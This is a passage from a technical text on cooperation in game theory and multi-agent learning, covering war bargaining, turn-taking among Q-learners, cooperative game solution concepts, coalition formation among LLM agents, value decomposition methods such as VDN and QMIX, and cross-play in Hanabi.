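With the small numbers, cutoffs were by far the most common way to cooperate. Among players who learned their partner's number after each round, 39 of 62 used the best cutoff. Alternating would have earned them slightly more, but it works only if the partner joins in. A player can start using a cutoff alone and gives up little by staying out on a 1 or a 2. With the large numbers, players gave up almost as much by staying out on a low number as on a high one, and nearly everyone who cooperated alternated.

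In the last two rounds, cooperation collapsed. With the large numbers, players had been staying out about 40 per cent of the time, but in the final round only 5 to 7 per cent. At least some of them had been cooperating to keep the arrangement going. The two friends would have no reason to stop taking turns in their last round, because the one whose turn it is to give way still gains by doing so.

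Taxi companies use both methods. Drivers at a stand are all equally close to the passenger, so the driver who arrived first takes the next one. When a passenger phones from elsewhere, the dispatcher announces the address and nearby drivers volunteer.

### When the loser can fight

The friends' lottery is self-enforcing because the loser gains nothing by refusing the result. In a dispute between states, the loser may be able to take the prize by force. War destroys lives and resources, so two states that agree on their chances of winning should both prefer a settlement that reflects those chances. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why states might still fail to reach one: they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, they can't commit to honouring a settlement, or the issue is indivisible.

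Suppose two states, A and B, each value a territory at 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 15. A expects 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting, and B expects 40 − 15 = 25. If they can divide the territory, both prefer any split that gives A between 45 and 75 to war. If they can't divide it, one state gets nothing and would rather fight. Fearon found this explanation the least convincing of the three because states can usually link several issues or make side payments.

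Robert Powell extended the objection in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War is a kind of lottery over the territory, but fighting causes losses for both sides. The states could instead hold a peaceful draw that gives A the territory with probability 0.6. A would then expect 60 and B 40, which is better for both than war. Powell concluded that both sides always prefer some agreement to fighting, even when the prize is indivisible, and that the real obstacle is their inability to commit to it.

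Powell shows that indivisibility alone cannot explain a war between such states. But if nobody can enforce the draw, the loser can either accept nothing or fight for an expected 45 if it is A, or 25 if it is B. Either loser would fight, and since both states can foresee this, a draw cannot settle the dispute. This is a commitment problem, as Powell says, but if the territory were divisible, the same two states could keep a 60–40 division without any enforcement, because each would hold more than it could expect to gain by fighting. In this example, war requires both an indivisible prize and a lack of enforcement. Calling it a commitment problem is correct but leaves out that these states need a commitment because the prize is indivisible.

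The loser of an unenforced lottery will respect the result only if fighting is worse than getting nothing. Here, the losses from war would have to exceed 60 for A and 40 for B. Mediators who cannot enforce an agreement might therefore do better to look for a way to divide the prize, or to give the loser something else, than to look for a fairer lottery.

Taking turns can sometimes work where a single draw would fail. Suppose the territory yields 10 per round and δ = 0.9, so holding it forever is again worth 100. If the states alternate, the one about to wait expects 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 47, which is more than either expects from war. Neither has a reason to fight as long as holding the territory doesn't make a state stronger. If possession raised A's chance of winning to 0.7, A would expect 55 from refusing to hand the territory over, and the arrangement would break down. Powell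 emphasizes such shifts in power in his broader theory, since they can make it impossible for a state to credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

### Equal shares without taking turns

Artificial agents that compete repeatedly for one prize can end up with nearly equal totals without learning to take turns. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire et al., 2026) demonstrates this with the Honey-Jar Game, in which two to ten agents start a few steps from a jar and repeatedly choose to move forward or stay. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several arrive together, but not all, each gets a small fixed share, such as 100/n in a group of n. If all arrive together, none gets anything. The agents then return to the start for the next episode.

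The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates from experience how much reward each action leads to in each situation and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. Each agent learned separately, without communicating with the others. The researchers compared them with agents that moved or stayed at random.

The turn-taking measure scores every run of n consecutive episodes. If each episode in the run has a single winner, the score is the fraction (number of different winners)/n, squared. With three agents, the sequence ABC scores 1, AAB scores 0.44 and AAA scores 0.11. Ties reduce the score further. The results below come from a companion paper, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026). Reward fairness is the agents' average total reward divided by the highest agent's total, and efficiency is the share of the available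 reward that the group collected.

| Agents | Reward fairness, learners | Efficiency, learners | Efficiency, random | Turn-taking, learners | Turn-taking, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

In groups of three or more, the learners took turns less than agents acting at random, yet reward fairness was above 0.9. *The Coordination Gap* reports one exception, a three-agent set-up in which it was 0.64. With two agents, one took nearly everything, and the problem did show up in reward fairness.

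Reward fairness doesn't detect the failure in larger groups because it compares only the agents' total rewards, which don't show the order of the rewards. In all three sequences below, each of the two agents wins four times, so reward fairness is 1.

| Winners in order | Longest wait for a win | Turn-taking score |
|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB | 1 episode | 1 |
| ABBAABBA | 2 episodes | 0.68 |
| AAAABBBB | 4 episodes | 0.36 |

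Totals can also be equal because the agents get in each other's way equally often. Some versions of the measure also leave out agents that received nothing. *The Coordination Gap* compares the lowest total with the highest among the remaining agents, so a complete monopoly scores a perfect 1.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that conventional measures conceal the failure. This is true of reward fairness, but comparing efficiency with the random baseline clearly reveals the problem. Three learners collected 52 per cent of the available reward, while three random agents collected 87 per cent. A researcher could tell from these figures that something had gone wrong, but not whether the agents were colliding or one was dominating.

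Within a single episode, an agent one step from the jar never gets less by moving than by staying, whatever the others do. Letting another agent win helps an agent only if the other gives way in a later episode. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that simple learners fail because they can't connect a reward with a choice made so much earlier. Turn-taking rose early in training, when the agents were still trying actions at random, then fell below the level expected from random play as they settled on fixed habits.

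Half of the set-ups also gave the agents no record of who had won before. Papadopoulos and colleagues claim that these agents could still have represented a rotation. This is doubtful because every episode starts from the same positions, so if the agents follow a fixed, non-random rule based only on positions, the same agent will win every time. The other agents could see who had won the previous episode, which is enough for a rotation in groups of any size, since each agent only needs to take its turn after a particular other agent has won. They failed too, which is stronger evidence against the learning method. A version based on a neural network did about as badly in a test with three agents and no memory. More capable learners, or agents that can communicate, might do better.

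Temporal fair division is the study of how to allocate things over time so that the allocation is fair along the way as well as at the end. Perfect alternation, where each of n agents wins exactly once in any n consecutive episodes, meets three standards: everyone gets an equal share, nobody is behind anyone else at the end of a cycle, and everyone waits equally long between wins. With two agents, A and B, the sequence of wins ABBAABBA meets the first two standards, since the agents are level after every second episode, but the waits vary between zero and two episodes. AAAABBBB meets only the first.

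Papadopoulos and colleagues propose a faster measure that compares each agent's average wait with the ideal and its number of wins with an equal share. It ranked their experiments almost exactly as the slower measures did, but averaging the waits can hide a long exclusion, just as adding up rewards can. For example, AAAABBBB scores a perfect 1 by their formula. Agent A waits 0, 0 and 0 episodes between its wins and 4 after the last one, which averages to the ideal of 1.

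Fairness at every step can also conflict with efficiency. *The Coordination Gap* cites a proof by Elkind and colleagues that sometimes no Pareto-efficient allocation can keep everyone from ever falling behind by more than one item. Such results usually assume a planner who can impose the schedule, but the agents in the Honey-Jar Game had to find one themselves.

Even a planner would have to decide what the agents care about. Strict alternation gives the steadiest access, which matters if an agent can't store what it wins. But if the agents discount the future, strict alternation favours whoever goes first. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, repeating the order ABBA instead of AB removes nearly 90 per cent of that advantage, but makes the waits less regular.

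## Which groups form, and how their gains are shared

In all the games so far, each player chose an action alone. Players can often do better by signing a contract first. Cooperative game theory studies who signs with whom and how they divide the proceeds. It assumes that any group of players, called a coalition, can make a binding agreement, and it does not model the individual actions members take to carry it out.

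### Dividing the earnings of one task

Suppose a coder, a designer and a tester can build an app. Only the coder can produce anything alone, but the others make the product more valuable. The characteristic function, v, gives the amount each coalition can earn without outside help.

| Coalition | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Coder alone | 6 |
| Designer alone, tester alone, or those two together | 0 |
| Coder and tester | 12 |
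| Coder and designer | 24 |
| All three | 33 |

A single number is enough to describe what a coalition can earn only if utility is transferable, meaning its members can divide the earnings in any proportion, as they can with money.

A division of the 33 is in the core if no coalition could earn more on its own than its members receive. An even split of 11 each is not in the core, because the coder and designer would get 22 together but could earn 24 without the tester. The tester can therefore get at most 33 − 24 = 9. By the same reasoning, the designer can get at most 21. The coder must get at least 6 but could get as much as 33, so the agents still have a lot to bargain over.

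The Shapley value gives a single division of the gains. If agents join the group one at a time and each receives the value it adds on joining, an agent's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Coder adds | Designer adds | Tester adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, designer, tester | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| Coder, tester, designer | 6 | 21 | 6 |
| Designer, coder, tester | 24 | 0 | 9 |
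| Designer, tester, coder | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, designer | 12 | 21 | 0 |
| Tester, designer, coder | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **19** | **10** | **4** |

With n agents, agent i receives the sum, over every coalition S that excludes i, of

[|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that this rule is the only one that divides the whole amount, gives interchangeable agents equal shares, gives nothing to an agent that never adds anything, and, when two games are added together, gives each agent the sum of its shares in the two games.

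The Shapley value can fall outside the core. Suppose a coder needs one tester and two equally good ones are available. The coder and either or both testers earn 12 together, and no other group earns anything. The Shapley value gives the coder 8 and each tester 2. But the coder and one tester could then drop the other and share 12 instead of 10. The only division in the core gives the coder all 12, because the testers can undercut each other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the Shapley value as what each agent contributed and the core as what each could insist on.

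### Convex games and the majority game

In the app example, the tester adds nothing to the designer alone, 6 to the coder alone and 9 to the two together. A game is convex if every agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. Convexity is the equivalent of increasing differences for coalitions.

Shapley proved in *Cores of convex games* (1971) that the core of a convex game is never empty. If agents join one at a time, in any order, and each is paid what it adds, no coalition can earn more by leaving. When each member of a coalition joined, the coalition's earlier members were already there, perhaps with other agents. By convexity, the new member added at least as much as it would have added to those earlier members alone. The amounts the members would have added that way sum to what the coalition could earn by itself, so together they already receive at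 least that much.

Every row of the table is therefore in the core, and so is the average of the rows. In an earlier memorandum, *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965), Shapley described the value of a convex game as the centre of gravity of the core's corners. The rows are those corners, though two orders can give the same corner.

The three-player majority game shows what can happen without convexity. Three players can divide 60 by majority vote, so any two can take all of it. A player adds 60 to one other player but nothing to a pair. For a division to be in the core, each of the three pairs must receive at least 60. Adding these requirements counts every player twice, so the three would need at least 90 between them. The core is empty, and any proposal invites a better offer:

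| Proposal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| C makes B a better offer | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| A makes C a better offer | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| B makes A a better offer | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The last proposal is the same as the first, even though each offer improved the payoffs of both players who agreed to it. Giving each player their Shapley value of 20 doesn't end the cycle, because any two players could still take 30 each. If all three could earn 90 by working together, an even split would be in the core, although the game is convex only if they could earn at least 120 together. Convexity guarantees a non-empty core, but this example shows that it isn't necessary for one.

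Overlapping skills can also make a team unstable. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) models teams of language-model agents in which a second agent with similar skills adds less than the first. Shapley's theorem doesn't apply to such teams, and Eslami leaves open whether their core can be non-empty. It is empty whenever skills overlap. If agents never add more to a team than they would earn alone, and sometimes add less, the team earns less than its members could earn separately, so it can't pay all of them enough to stay. This assumes that an agent who leaves can still sell the same work. If the client will pay for only one solution, leaving is a weaker threat.

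### When the agents cannot share the gain

Players cannot always use money to even out their gains, as in the case of the indivisible prizes. In a game without transferable utility, each coalition has a set of possible outcomes, each listing what every member gets. An outcome is in the core if no coalition can achieve another outcome that all its members prefer. *Cores of Convex Games Without Side Payments* proves that convex games of this kind also have a non-empty core.

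In a hedonic game, agents care only about who is in their own group, as students might when choosing whom to study with. An outcome is a partition, which places every agent in exactly one group. Suppose A most wants to work with B, B with C, and C with A. Each would accept the other partner rather than work alone, but would rather work alone than in a group of three. No partition is stable:

| Partition | What happens next |
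|---|---|
| A with B, C alone | B leaves A and joins C |
| B with C, A alone | C leaves B and joins A |
| A with C, B alone | A leaves C and joins B |
| Everyone alone | Any agent joins another |
| All three together | Any agent leaves to work alone |

Researchers use several definitions of stability. A partition is core-stable if no set of agents would all prefer to form a new group. It is Nash-stable if no agent wants to move to another group or to work alone, and individually stable if no agent wants to make a move that the receiving group would accept. All five partitions above fail all three tests.

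The tests can also give different results. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an example in which a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one 0.25, and each earns 0.32 if they work together. The weak agent prefers working together and the strong one prefers working alone, so no partition is Nash-stable. Working separately is still individually stable, because the strong agent would refuse the weak one.

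*Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game* (Suryapratim Banerjee, Hideo Konishi and Tayfun Sönmez, 2001) shows that a core-stable outcome exists if every set of agents contains a group that all its members prefer to any other group they could form within that set. That group forms first, since none of its members could do better, and the same rule then applies to the remaining agents. The example fails this condition because B would leave A's favourite group to work with C.

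Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, give a condition that guarantees a Nash-stable partition exists. Each pair of agents has a single number for how much each values being with the other, and an agent's payoff is the sum of its numbers with the other members of its group. When an agent gains by moving, the total of the numbers within groups rises by the same amount. No partition can therefore recur, and since there are finitely many, the moves eventually stop at a Nash-stable one. A cycle like the one above cannot arise, because A and B's number would have to be larger than A and C's, which would have to be larger than B and C's, which would have to be larger than A and B's.

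### Searching for the best partition

A planner who controls all the agents may simply want the partition with the highest total value. Computer scientists call the problem of finding it coalition structure generation. The number of partitions of n agents is the nth Bell number, which grows much faster than the number of coalitions.

| Agents | Coalitions | Partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 52 |
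| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion |

Dynamic programming finds the best partition of the agents without checking every one. Starting with the smallest sets of agents, it compares the value of each whole set to the best total from splitting it in two, and stores the better result. This takes roughly 3ⁿ steps for n agents, or 3.5 billion for 20. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (2024) notes that the algorithm guarantees an optimal answer only once it finishes.

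Anytime algorithms can stop early and still guarantee a partition worth at least a known fraction of the optimum. The first, by Tuomas Sandholm and colleagues in 1999, begins with the grand coalition, which contains every agent, and all the partitions into two coalitions. For 20 agents, that makes 524,288 partitions, and every possible coalition appears in at least one of them. The best partition has at most 20 coalitions, so its most valuable coalition is worth at least a twentieth of the total. If no coalition has a negative value, this first step therefore finds a partition worth at least 5 per cent of the optimum. Talal Rahwan and colleagues (2009) made the search faster by sorting partitions by the sizes of their coalitions, such as 10, 6 and 4. If the best coalitions of those sizes would together be worth less than a partition already found, the algorithm can skip every partition with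 those sizes.

Other methods are faster but offer weaker guarantees. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) shows that two approximate methods are very likely to get close to the optimum in polynomial time. This result assumes that coalition values follow a simple random model, which may not hold for real teams.

Eslami studies the easier problem of choosing one team for a task. A greedy rule keeps adding the agent that contributes most, as long as its contribution exceeds the cost of running it. In 500 simulated tasks with eight candidates, the rule achieved 99.5 per cent of the best possible value with about two agents per task, while using all eight achieved 39 per cent. When Eslami gave certain pairs a bonus for working together, the rule's result fell to as little as 66 per cent. The tasks and skills were just numbers, so these results don't show how well the rule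 would work with real language models.

The app example shows why this rule works poorly when skills are complementary. If each agent costs 8 to run, the rule produces an empty team because even the coder adds only 6 alone, although all three together would earn 33 at a cost of 24. Complementary skills make it easier to divide the gains stably but harder to find the team by adding one agent at a time. Overlapping skills have the opposite effects.

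### Credit and stability in teams of artificial agents

Calculating Shapley values directly for a team of language-model agents means running the task with every subset of agents. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate the values from a single run. A language model traces each scored part of the final answer back to the agents whose statements that part relied on, and those agents share the credit. In a medical question-answering task with three agents, this replaced seven runs with one, which cut model calls by 85.7 per cent. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the directly calculated values.

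A single run cannot directly show what would have happened without a particular agent. In more complex teams, Jiang and colleagues found that some agents received little credit but did a lot of damage when they failed. Their method seems better suited to explaining how a team produced an answer than to deciding which agents it can do without. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), self-interested language-model agents negotiate payments based on estimated contributions.

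*Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) builds on the nucleolus, the division that makes the largest dissatisfaction of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. A coalition's dissatisfaction is what it could earn alone minus what its members receive. In the app example, the nucleolus gives the coder 18, the designer 10.5 and the tester 4.5. The nucleolus always selects a division, and that division is in the core whenever the core is non-empty. The paper's training rule approximates the nucleolus because it uses only the largest dissatisfaction.

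Li and colleagues compared their method with four others on six combat maps from the video game StarCraft. On a map with eight units against nine, it won nearly 80 per cent of battles, compared with about 50 per cent for the next best method. On several other maps, at least one rival came close to matching it. In a separate task where eight predators chased four prey, an older method learned more slowly but eventually did better. Li and colleagues credit the gains to agents forming small teams, but their direct evidence for such teams comes from observing battles on three maps.

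Guo and colleagues let six agents, based on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, choose their own groups for answering questions. In each round, the agents said whether they wanted to change groups, and one could move. The table shows how often the final groups were Nash-stable.

| Instructions to the agents | Stable | Same preference when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| State a preference | 41.8% | 64% |
| Reason step by step first | 58.4% | 74% |
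| Compare skills, expected results and coordination costs first | 73.2% | 86% |

With the most detailed instructions, stability fell from 82 per cent with four agents to 57 per cent with ten. These results come from 2024 models, and newer models may be more consistent.

Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so a partition could count as stable even if agents would have earned more elsewhere. The paper's payoff formula suggests that this happened often. With the published skill scores, it gives every agent at least 0.51 alone and at most about 0.20 in any group, so the only stable partition would have everyone working alone. The groups in the study averaged 2.1 members. The formula may overstate how much coordination lowers payoffs, or the agents may have misjudged this. Either way, the stability figures measure whether agents keep to their stated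 preferences, not whether they chose good groups.

### Who makes the agreement binding?

Critics often object that cooperative game theory assumes the cooperation that most needs explaining. Suppose the three app builders divide whatever they earn in the ratio 19:10:4, and testing takes effort that the tester values at 2. Testing raises the team's total from 24 to 33 but raises the tester's share by only about 1.1, so the tester would do better to skip it. The team can expect to earn 33 only if someone can check the tester's work and withhold payment if it isn't done.

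Even if a contract is perfectly enforced, some players may not sign it. In the linear public goods game with three players, suppose each player has one unit and the factor α is 1.8, so each contributed unit returns 0.6 to every player. If all three sign a contract to contribute, each gets 1.8. If only two sign, they still gain by contributing, because each unit returns 1.2 to the pair. They get 1.2 each, and the third player, who keeps their own unit and benefits from the other two, gets 2.2. Each player would therefore prefer to stay out while the other two sign, much as each driver in the snowdrift would prefer that the other dig.

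The characteristic function hides this problem because it gives a lone player a single value, even though that player gets 1 if the others stop contributing and 2.2 if they continue. If the value is set at 1, an even split is in the core and full cooperation looks stable. If it is set at 2.2, the three players would need 6.6 in total to be satisfied, but the group has only 5.4. The objection is therefore strongest when outsiders benefit from what a coalition does. It is weaker in the app example, where an agent who leaves gets nothing from what the others sell.

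Hedonic games need less enforcement. A Nash-stable partition is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each agent chooses a group and no group can turn anyone away. The members therefore need no contract to stay together, though they may still need one to make each other work.

The StarCraft agents cannot leave, because a single training program controls them and they share one reward. The core and the nucleolus are used here to assign credit, and the measure of success is whether the agents learn to win more often. Stability in the original sense matters more for agents with different owners, who can take their work elsewhere and can also hold one another to a contract.

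## Learning complementary actions with a shared reward

The StarCraft agents share one reward, so each gains whenever the team does and has no reason to defect. Suppose the two hunters from the Stag Hunt pool their catch and split it evenly. Each then gets 4 if both hunt stag, 2 if both hunt hare, and 1.5 if they choose differently. Hunting stag is now worthwhile if the partner has at least a one-sixth chance of doing the same, down from two-thirds without sharing.

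Agents that share a reward can still fail to coordinate. The best joint plan is always an equilibrium, but so is hunting hare together, since a hunter who switches to stag alone lowers the shared reward from 2 to 1.5. Agents that learn by trial and error may settle on a poor equilibrium, and agents that have learned to work well together may fail with a new partner.

### The team model

Researchers usually describe such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent chooses its own actions, no agent need see the whole situation, and what happens next depends only on the current situation and the actions taken. The model consists of:

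- n agents and a set S of states, each describing the whole situation
- a set of actions A_i and a set of observations O_i for each agent i
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) leads from state s to state s′
- a rule that determines what each agent observes in each state
- a reward R(s, a), which every agent receives
- a number of steps H and a discount factor δ

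An agent's policy, π_i(a_i | h_i), gives the probability of each action after the history h_i of what that agent has seen and done. The team wants the joint policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[R_0 + δR_1 + … + δ^(H−1) R_(H−1)],

where R_t is the reward at step t. In StarCraft, the state includes the position and health of every unit, but each unit sees only what is nearby.

A shared reward also makes it harder for agents to learn from experience. Du, Leibo and colleagues point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) that if one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, both receive the same reward, so they can't tell from it which of them helped.

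### The climbing game

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied this difficulty in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). In their climbing game, two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the amount in the table. The last column gives agent 1's average reward if agent 2 picks at random.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c | Average |
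|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The best outcome is for both agents to play a, but a has the lowest average reward for agent 1. For agent 2, the averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so c again has the highest.

An independent learner treats its partner as part of the environment. After playing action x and receiving r, it updates its estimate by

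Q(x) ← (1 − η)Q(x) + ηr,

where η is a small step size. The estimate therefore approaches the average reward over whatever the partner has been doing. At the start both agents act almost at random, and both learn to prefer c. Once agent 2 usually plays c, agent 1 can do slightly better with b, which earns 6 instead of 5. Agent 2 can then raise the reward to 7 by playing b too. The agents have no reason to go further, because switching to a alone gives −30. Even if agent 1 knew that its partner would play either a or b, it would do best with a only if the partner played a more than 73 per cent of the time.

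This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. The agents judge an action by its average reward over many partner actions instead of its reward with the right one. Like a risk-dominant action, action c is attractive because it does best against an unpredictable partner. The example needs a third action because, in a two-action team game where both mismatches give the same reward, that reward counts equally in both averages. The action with the better matched outcome then also has the better average. The hunters who pool their catch play such a game.

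The problem gets worse with more agents. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a climbing game for n agents, in which the reward is n if everyone plays *a*, 0 if only some do, and n/2 if nobody does. Against partners who choose at random among three actions, playing *a* earns n/3^(n−1) on average, and either of the other two actions earns 2^(n−2) times as much. With two agents the averages are equal, but with six, *a* earns 0.02 and each of the other actions earns 0.40.

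### Training together, acting apart

Agents that must act separately can still train together. During training in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and all agents' actions, as long as each agent's final policy needs only that agent's observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

Shared information does not by itself prevent relative overgeneralisation. In many algorithms, a critic estimates how good actions are, and each agent uses these estimates to adjust its policy. A central critic can learn that two agents playing *a* together earn 11. But when agent 1 tries *a* while agent 2 still acts at random, the critic's estimates are 11, −30 and 0 equally often, and their average still discourages agent 1 from playing *a*. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the climbing game to show that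 such a critic gives the same updates on average as independent learning.

Another approach is to learn the value of each joint action and have each agent choose its part of the best one. With three actions each, n agents have 3ⁿ joint actions, and in the 2019 experiments on the n-agent game, a network that treated each joint action separately could not learn the correct values in the time allowed. Each agent must also find its own part without seeing what the others are doing. Value decomposition addresses both problems by building the team's value, Q_tot, from a smaller function Q_i for each agent.

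Value-Decomposition Networks, or VDN, which Peter Sunehag and colleagues published in 2018, simply add these functions:

Q_tot = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n.

Training fits the sum of the agents' terms to the shared reward, which also divides the credit among the agents. They can then maximize the sum by each maximizing its own term. But in a sum, changing one agent's action changes the total by the same amount whatever the others do. In the climbing game, agent 1's switch from c to a raises the reward by 11 if its partner plays a and lowers it by 30 if the partner plays b. If all nine pairs of actions are equally common in training, the best additive fit assigns −9.2 to both agents playing a and 8.8 to both playing c, while the true values are 11 and 5.

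QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues also published in 2018, replaces the sum with a more flexible function of the individual values and the state. Its only restriction is that raising one agent's value can never lower the total:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every i.

Each agent can still maximize its own term. QMIX can represent some complements that VDN can't, such as a reward that arrives only if both agents push a door, because pushing is never worse than standing idle. It can't represent an action that is better than another for some of the partner's actions and worse for others. If Q_1 is higher for a than for c, then Q_tot must be at least as high for a as for c whatever agent 2 does, which is wrong when agent 2 plays b. When all nine action pairs are equally common, underestimating the reward of 11 produces a smaller error than underestimating the losses of 30, so QMIX too learns to avoid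 a.

Both methods could still represent the policy of always playing a. If the agents already followed it, nearly all their data would come from the outcome worth 11, and their estimates would favor a. But agents that start with random play have difficulty reaching this policy.

### Repairs and their costs

QTRAN, which Kyunghwan Son and colleagues published in 2019, learns an unrestricted estimate of the joint values alongside a sum of individual ones. The sum has to be exact only for the best joint action, and for others it may be too high but not too low. In the climbing game, each agent could value a at 5.5, b at 3.5 and c at 3. The sum for both playing a is then 11, which is correct, and every other sum is lower than 11 but at least as high as the true reward. The drawbacks are that QTRAN still has to learn the joint values, and that training enforces the conditions on the sum only approximately,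 by penalizing violations.

QPLEX, which Jianhao Wang and colleagues published in 2021, starts from the value of the best joint action and subtracts an amount for each agent that departs from it. Each amount can depend on what all the agents do. Starting from 11, QPLEX can subtract 41 when only one agent switches to action b, giving −30, and 2 for each agent when both switch, giving 7. It can therefore represent the whole table. However, it needs enough data to learn all these amounts, and it may still not find the best joint action if the agents stop trying action a too early.

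Optimistic learners can value each action by the highest reward it has produced instead of the average. After enough exploration, both agents value a at 11 and b at 7, and neither values c above 6, so both choose a. This method needs no shared information, but it fails when rewards are random. For example, if the reward when both play c were either 14 or −4 with equal probability, the average would still be 5, but optimistic agents would value c at 14 and choose it.

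Lenient learners compromise by ignoring many low rewards early on, when the partner is probably still exploring, and fewer later. According to *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent that stays lenient can be misled by lucky rewards, while one that returns to averaging rewards can fall back into relative overgeneralisation. The paper's method tracks the range of rewards that an action normally brings and discards results below that range as coordination failures. It was developed for a game in which two firefighters must choose matching equipment or actions while civilians get in their way. The method could also discard a rare but genuine loss as if it were a partner's mistake.

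Changing the task can also help agents overcome relative overgeneralisation. Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found that this problem affects both algorithms that learn values and those that adjust policies directly. Their method first trains agents on versions of the task with altered rewards, then transfers what the agents have learned to the original task. This improved QMIX and two other algorithms on tasks where the problem was severe, but someone has to design the easier versions.

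### Why trained partners fail with strangers

Even a team that finds the best joint policy may have relied on an arbitrary convention. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate this with another shared-reward game:

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
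| **b** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **c** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair that trains together will learn to play either a or b and earn 2. The game favours neither, so separate training runs will settle on each about half the time. If agents from different runs meet, they earn 2 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of 0, whereas they would have earned 1 by playing c.

Testing an agent with copies of itself, or with the partners it trained with, is called self-play. Cross-play tests it with agents from other training runs. For two joint policies π and π′, the cross-play score is

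½[J(π_1, π′_2) + J(π′_1, π_2)],

so each policy gets a turn in each role. A self-play score far above the cross-play score is a sign that the agents depend on conventions that strangers don't share.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed zero-shot coordination in 2020 as a way to study this problem. In this setting, developers may agree on a general training method but not on conventions for a particular game, and their agents must cooperate the first time they meet. Their method, Other-Play, randomly swaps equivalent actions during training. In the game above, if both agents played a, the swap would turn one agent's a into b half the time, and they would earn 0 on average. Playing c would still earn 1, so Other-Play selects c. The method requires developers to know in advance which actions and observations are equivalent, and it can still leave several incompatible policies that score equally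 well.

Real developers would also write their own versions of the training code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by training 22 versions of Other-Play on Yokai, a cooperative card game. They discarded half for poor self-play. Agents from the rest averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The small gap is reassuring, but one team wrote all the versions using the same underlying algorithm, so independent developers' code might differ more.

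### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Under the usual research rules, a third mistake ends the game with a score of 0. A convention can make one hint carry a lot of information, but a partner who interprets the hint differently may play the wrong card.

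Before 2025, studies usually found that ordinary self-play produced excellent teams that failed in cross-play, and that avoiding this required specialised methods such as Other-Play. Forkel and colleagues showed that much of this failure came from one training setting, the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly agents are rewarded for keeping their choices random while they learn. After training, each agent takes its most likely action.

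| Players | Self-play, coefficient 0.01 | Cross-play, coefficient 0.01 | Self-play, higher coefficient | Cross-play, higher coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The higher coefficient was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. A different network design raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. Two-player Hanabi between separately trained copies of one algorithm is therefore close to solved, since some shuffles of the deck make a perfect score of 25 impossible.

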